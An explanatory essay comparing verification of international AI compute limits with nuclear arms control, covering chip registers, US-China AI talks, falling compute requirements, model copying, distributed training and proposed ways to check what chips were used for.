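Inspectors can count numbered chips without having to account for powder stuck in a glove box, as they must with nuclear material. But most chips belong to private companies that rent them out and keep what runs on them confidential. A customer in another country could use a chip for a forbidden training run while it stays at its registered location in a data centre. Inspectors who confirmed the location would learn only which chips could have been used for the run.

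Checking how chips are used means getting closer to an AI company's most valuable assets, its models and training methods. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make such checks credible without exposing these secrets. The chips' location is less sensitive. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so disclosing data centre addresses should be possible. Companies might still object to competitors learning how many chips they have.

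Tracking devices can themselves create suspicion. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, could reveal its location or be shut off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such "backdoors". Inspectors can avoid this objection by checking serial numbers, because the chip doesn't report anything, but they have to be on site.

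### Talks between the United States and China

After the American and Chinese presidents met in Washington in late September 2026, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two sides might arrange to notify each other of incidents, but did not expect them to discuss comprehensive rules for AI. One of them, the technology analyst Paul Triolo, said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents.

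China's foreign ministry called its AI dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wanted the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief that a UN advisory board published on how outsiders could verify the way companies train and test advanced AI.

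In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state news report, quotes his speech. As of 17 November, the first talks were still due that month, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The plans in these reports cover warnings and testing, and would not require either country to reveal how many chips it has or where it keeps them.

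## Whether limiting computing power limits AI as limiting fissile material limits bombs

Even a complete register of chips would give governments less control over AI than a complete account of plutonium gives them over bombs. The amount of plutonium in a typical bomb has fallen by about a third since 1945, while the computing power needed to train an AI system of a given ability falls several-fold every year. Each new bomb also needs its own plutonium, but anyone who has a trained AI system can copy it. Limiting computing power could still slow the most advanced work, because the largest training runs need thousands of chips.

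### AI has no critical mass

Physics fixes the critical mass of plutonium in a given form. Critics dispute the IAEA's planning figure of 8 kg, but the amount needed for a bomb hardly changes over time. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and a typical modern warhead contains about 4 kg.

No comparable constant links compute to what an AI system can do. Larger training runs generally produce more capable systems, but nobody can calculate how many operations it takes before a system can, say, help design a weapon. Even measuring capability requires some arbitrary choices. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 AI models on 38 tests into a single scale. They assumed that

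score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. Adding the same amount to every C and D changes none of the predictions, so the researchers had to pick a zero point. They chose the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning.

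On this scale OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scores 1.60 and GPT-5, released in 2025, scores 2.65. The scale is useful for measuring progress, but negotiators couldn't simply ban models above 3, because nobody knows which dangers begin there. A single number also leaves out differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a programming test, and several of them did worse than predicted on a test that used images.

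Proposals to limit compute use it as a stand-in for AI capability. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that Cold War treaties also used a stand-in. They restricted whole classes of missiles, including some that could carry conventional warheads, because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify. A missile's range was a fairly stable guide to the threat it posed, but compute is a less stable guide to the threat from AI because developers keep learning to do more with the same amount.

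### How quickly a fixed limit loosens

Better designs, training methods and data let developers match an older model with fewer operations. If the number needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a limit of L operations permits a model that would originally have taken

L × g^t operations.

Estimates of g vary widely. A 2024 paper led by Ho put it at about 3, based on models from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues now estimate about 6, with a range of 1 to 50.

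MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives higher figures, based on models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, its author drew a line through the models that had reached that level with the least training compute. Across these lines, the compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average factor of 60. The author expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance of it being between 2 and 200.

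The table applies these estimates to MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and let an owner keep at most 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored site. The last column shows how long 16 H100s would take, if they ran at full speed, to train a model that matches one that needed 10²⁴ operations when the treaty began.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Fall over two years | What a limit of 10²⁴ then permits | Time for 16 H100s |
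|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, low end | 1× | 1× | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| Ho's 2024 paper | 3× | 9× | 9 × 10²⁴ | 80 days |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6× | 36× | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 20 days |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 256× | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 3 days |
| Ho and colleagues, high end | 50× | 2,500× | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 7 hours |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 3,600× | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 5 hours |

By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, after two years a legal training run could match a model that originally took more than three times the compute of a very large 2023 run.

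All these estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that they depend on limited data and dubious statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of those assumptions could change the results nearly tenfold. Commenters on MIRI's post gave reasons to think its figures are too high. Developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the tests, and test questions may have leaked into the training data. Newer models also often work longer on each answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use. The figures of 16 and 60 may well be overestimates, but even if the factor were only 3 a year, the compute needed would fall 243-fold in five years.

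A treaty might itself slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most past gains to changes that help large training runs more than small ones. By its estimate, two such changes account for 88% of the improvement at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. They are the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. If future gains also depend on scale, keeping every training run small would reduce those gains, and the limit would loosen more slowly than the table shows. But the 88% figure is partly an extrapolation, and it is weak evidence of which improvements developers will find next.

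The treaty's members could also lower the limit as methods improve, as Baker suggests. If g is 6, holding capability at its starting level for two years would mean cutting the limit from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²² operations. If g is 16, the limit would have to fall to 4 × 10²¹, below the level at which the draft treaty starts monitoring training. Each cut would bring more owners and more ordinary computing under inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that a training task requiring 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later, assuming a threefold improvement each year. Inspectors would therefore have to widen their coverage over time or monitor many more chips from the start.

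MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. That would mean policing knowledge, which the consultants of 1946 rejected as a basis for nuclear control. AI systems may also do much of this research in the future. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if this made software progress accelerate in a self-reinforcing way, a hardware shortage would not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. But testing new methods requires chips, so a compute limit might slow even automated research, though nobody has shown by how much.

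A compute limit looks more useful for slowing the most advanced systems than for keeping a particular ability permanently out of reach. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that, over ten years, compute grew by seven orders of magnitude while better methods added the equivalent of slightly more than four. By that count, freezing compute at the start of the decade would have removed nearly two-thirds of the total orders of magnitude gained.

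### Copying a trained model

Each bomb a state builds takes about as much plutonium as the last, so its stock of material limits its arsenal. A trained AI model is a computer file that can be copied without repeating the training. DeepSeek's published R1 model is about 700 gigabytes, which anyone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download in about an hour and a half.

Late detection is therefore a bigger problem for AI. Inspectors who discover a month late that 8 kg of plutonium is missing are looking for enough material for one bomb. If they discover a forbidden training run a month late, copies of the model could be anywhere, and seizing the chips would not get them back. The model may spread even if its developer did not mean to share it, as happened in 2023 when someone leaked Meta's LLaMA online after the company had tried to restrict access.

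Many developers release their models deliberately. Lamberth and Scharre report that open equivalents of two OpenAI systems, the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E, appeared after 14 and 15 months. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag between the best closed models and the best open ones at about three months. A country without the chips to train an advanced model could soon obtain a similar one if a developer somewhere published it. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that chip export controls may need to be paired with export controls on trained models. Controls on models would be harder to enforce, because a model can be sent abroad over the internet without passing through customs.

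Using a model takes far less compute than training it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The trained model then takes about 2 × N operations to produce each token. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would have to produce about 30 trillion tokens before its use took as much compute as its training. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty exempts have enough memory to run R1.

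But sixteen chips can run only a few copies of such a model, while a company with 100,000 chips can run thousands. Limiting compute can therefore still constrain harms that require many copies working at once, such as a mass hacking campaign. It does much less when one good answer is enough, for example to someone trying to make a weapon.

Further training can also take little compute. DeepSeek reported that the extra training that turned its base model into R1, which reasons through problems step by step, took about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with about 2.8 million for the base model. Anyone who starts from a published model can add substantial abilities with perhaps 5% of the original compute. They can also have the model spend longer on each answer, which improves results on many problems and doesn't count towards a limit on training compute.

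### Training across many sites

Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange results after every step. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published an alternative called DiLoCo, in which separate groups of chips each train a copy of the model for hundreds of steps and then combine their changes. In their experiment, eight groups performed as well as chips that exchanged results after every step, while sending 500 times less data.

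In late 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, that took about 6 × 10²² operations. Up to 14 servers on three continents took part at once. The company reported that the chips spent 96% of their time computing when all the servers were in the United States, and 83% when they were spread around the world. A worldwide run would therefore take only about a fifth longer than one with no pauses for communication. In May 2025 Prime Intellect reported using scattered computers to further train a 32-billion-parameter model. This stage of training suits scattered computers because most of them generate answers independently.

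Each server used to train INTELLECT-1 held eight H100s, half the number that MIRI's draft treaty would let an owner keep unmonitored. The servers averaged roughly 40% of the chips' full speed while computing. At that rate, five owners with 16 chips each could together reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations in about a year, even though inspectors would find a lawful number of chips at every site.

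Larger models are harder to train this way. Each server had to hold a complete copy of INTELLECT-1, which is easy for a 10-billion-parameter model but not for one many times larger. The group also has to send more data as the model grows. One very large training run in 2023 used about 170 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. Prime Intellect also worked openly, whereas a secret group would have to trust every member and disguise its internet traffic. In April 2026 MIRI published a post about catching illicit distributed training and whether such runs could undermine international restrictions.

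### Checking what chips are used for

Inspectors can find every registered chip and still not know what the chips have been computing. Civil enrichment plants pose a similar problem, but swipe samples there can expose a cheating operator. Baker finds no obvious precedent in nuclear arms control for checking how someone has used a computer. Software is also much easier to change than a centrifuge plant. Scharre and Lamberth note in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Center for a New American Security, 2022) that a state could update its software as soon as the inspectors left.

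Shavit wants chips to save fingerprints of the model, short strings of characters from which inspectors could not reconstruct it. The owner would privately keep the training data and code, along with saved versions of the model from different stages of training.

Inspectors would later pick some fingerprints and ask the owner to produce the matching saved versions. To check that the owner had not invented the training record, they would repeat a short stretch of the training and see whether it turned one saved version into the next. They could do this on a computer that both sides trusted and that reported only whether the training had followed the rules. The detector in the Trilateral Initiative protected warhead designs in much the same way.

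The method needs chips whose built-in software the owner can't alter, and ordinary AI chips don't keep the records it relies on. Repeating a training run also doesn't give exactly the same numbers, because chips working in parallel round their results slightly differently. Inspectors would therefore have to allow a margin of error, and a cheat might hide something within it. When Baker wrote in 2023, methods for checking chips securely, privately and at an acceptable price still had to be developed. In May 2026, MIRI was surveying "side channels", indirect signals through which a data centre can leak secrets, and the defences that operators could add to existing buildings.

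These methods would work better for enforcing a limit on the size of training runs than for enforcing a ban on dangerous abilities. Researchers can look for patterns inside a trained model, but Fujimoto and Benz (2026) judge in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that this work doesn't yet give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. So an inspector might be able to confirm that a model took fewer than 10²⁴ operations to train, but not determine whether it was safe.

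### Arguments over the nuclear comparison

In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, McNamara (2024) doubts that a treaty like the Non-Proliferation Treaty would work as well for AI. Nuclear weapons are hard to reproduce, while many AI technologies are easy to copy once someone has paid for the original innovation. AI also affects so much of society that governments would struggle to agree on which dangers to prohibit. But he thinks governments can track the chips used for training much as they track weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. His objection about copying applies most strongly to models that already exist, and a limit on training would take effect before there was a model to copy.

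Fujimoto and Benz favour arms control for military AI, but they see a serious difficulty because no instrument can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Nuclear verification, by contrast, relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently. Under the INF treaty, for example, inspectors used neutron detectors to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside.

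Fujimoto and Benz think AI may be closer to biology than to nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no formal verification system after decades of talks, which they attribute to the number of companies and governments involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the peaceful uses of nearly all the technology. All three conditions apply to AI. The largest training runs are an exception because they need thousands of specialised chips and many megawatts of power, whereas dangerous biological work can fit in an ordinary laboratory. The biological comparison is therefore more convincing for small models and for models already in circulation.

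Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting compute only for military AI, where they expect compute to be more closely related to risk. They present this relationship as a hypothesis for researchers to test. Even if it is correct, an army could adapt a civilian model with little further training, and a limit on military compute would not cover most of that model's training.

Baker defends the comparison by arguing that nuclear inspectors have already dealt with similar problems. They check equipment that has both peaceful and military uses, protect secrets, and work with companies as well as governments. He argues that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of verifying large training runs would be no worse. The concentrated supply of advanced chips also supports his case, but it may not last. Lamberth and Scharre note that American export controls give equipment makers a reason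 to design machines without American technology for the Chinese market. Several companies can also already build leading models. In Ho and colleagues' 2025 ranking, the top ten models, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and others, were within about four months' progress of one another.

Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand. International safeguards at first covered only research reactors, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. That expansion took decades, but 8 kg of plutonium remained about as useful for making a bomb throughout. If the compute needed for a given AI ability falls 36-fold in two years, a system that expands that slowly may always be enforcing an outdated limit.

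Lamberth and Scharre's best argument is that compute controls can work even if they are "leaky", since anyone barred from advanced AI would need many chips to evade them. A training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 3,900 H100s running at full speed for a month, so a smuggler who obtains 100 chips is far short. But if better methods reduce the computing power needed sixfold a year, the same capability needs only about 107 chips two years later. Governments could tolerate small leaks only if they lowered the limit and strengthened enforcement as methods improved.

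CNAS found that bans on new technologies are more likely to last when they target a weapon's purpose instead of technical details that may change. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers, for example, covers weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, whatever their power. An earlier ban on poison gas covered only gas released from projectiles, and Germany released it from canisters in the First World War. A compute threshold is a technical detail that dates quickly, but a rule based on what an AI system is for would be much harder to verify.

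Governments would also have to want the limit. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, which helps explain why most states gave up chemical weapons while nuclear disarmament has not happened. Many armed forces expect AI to be decisive, so they will be reluctant to restrict it. The United States and the Soviet Union did limit weapons they valued highly, but only two countries had to agree, and each could check most of what the other was doing.
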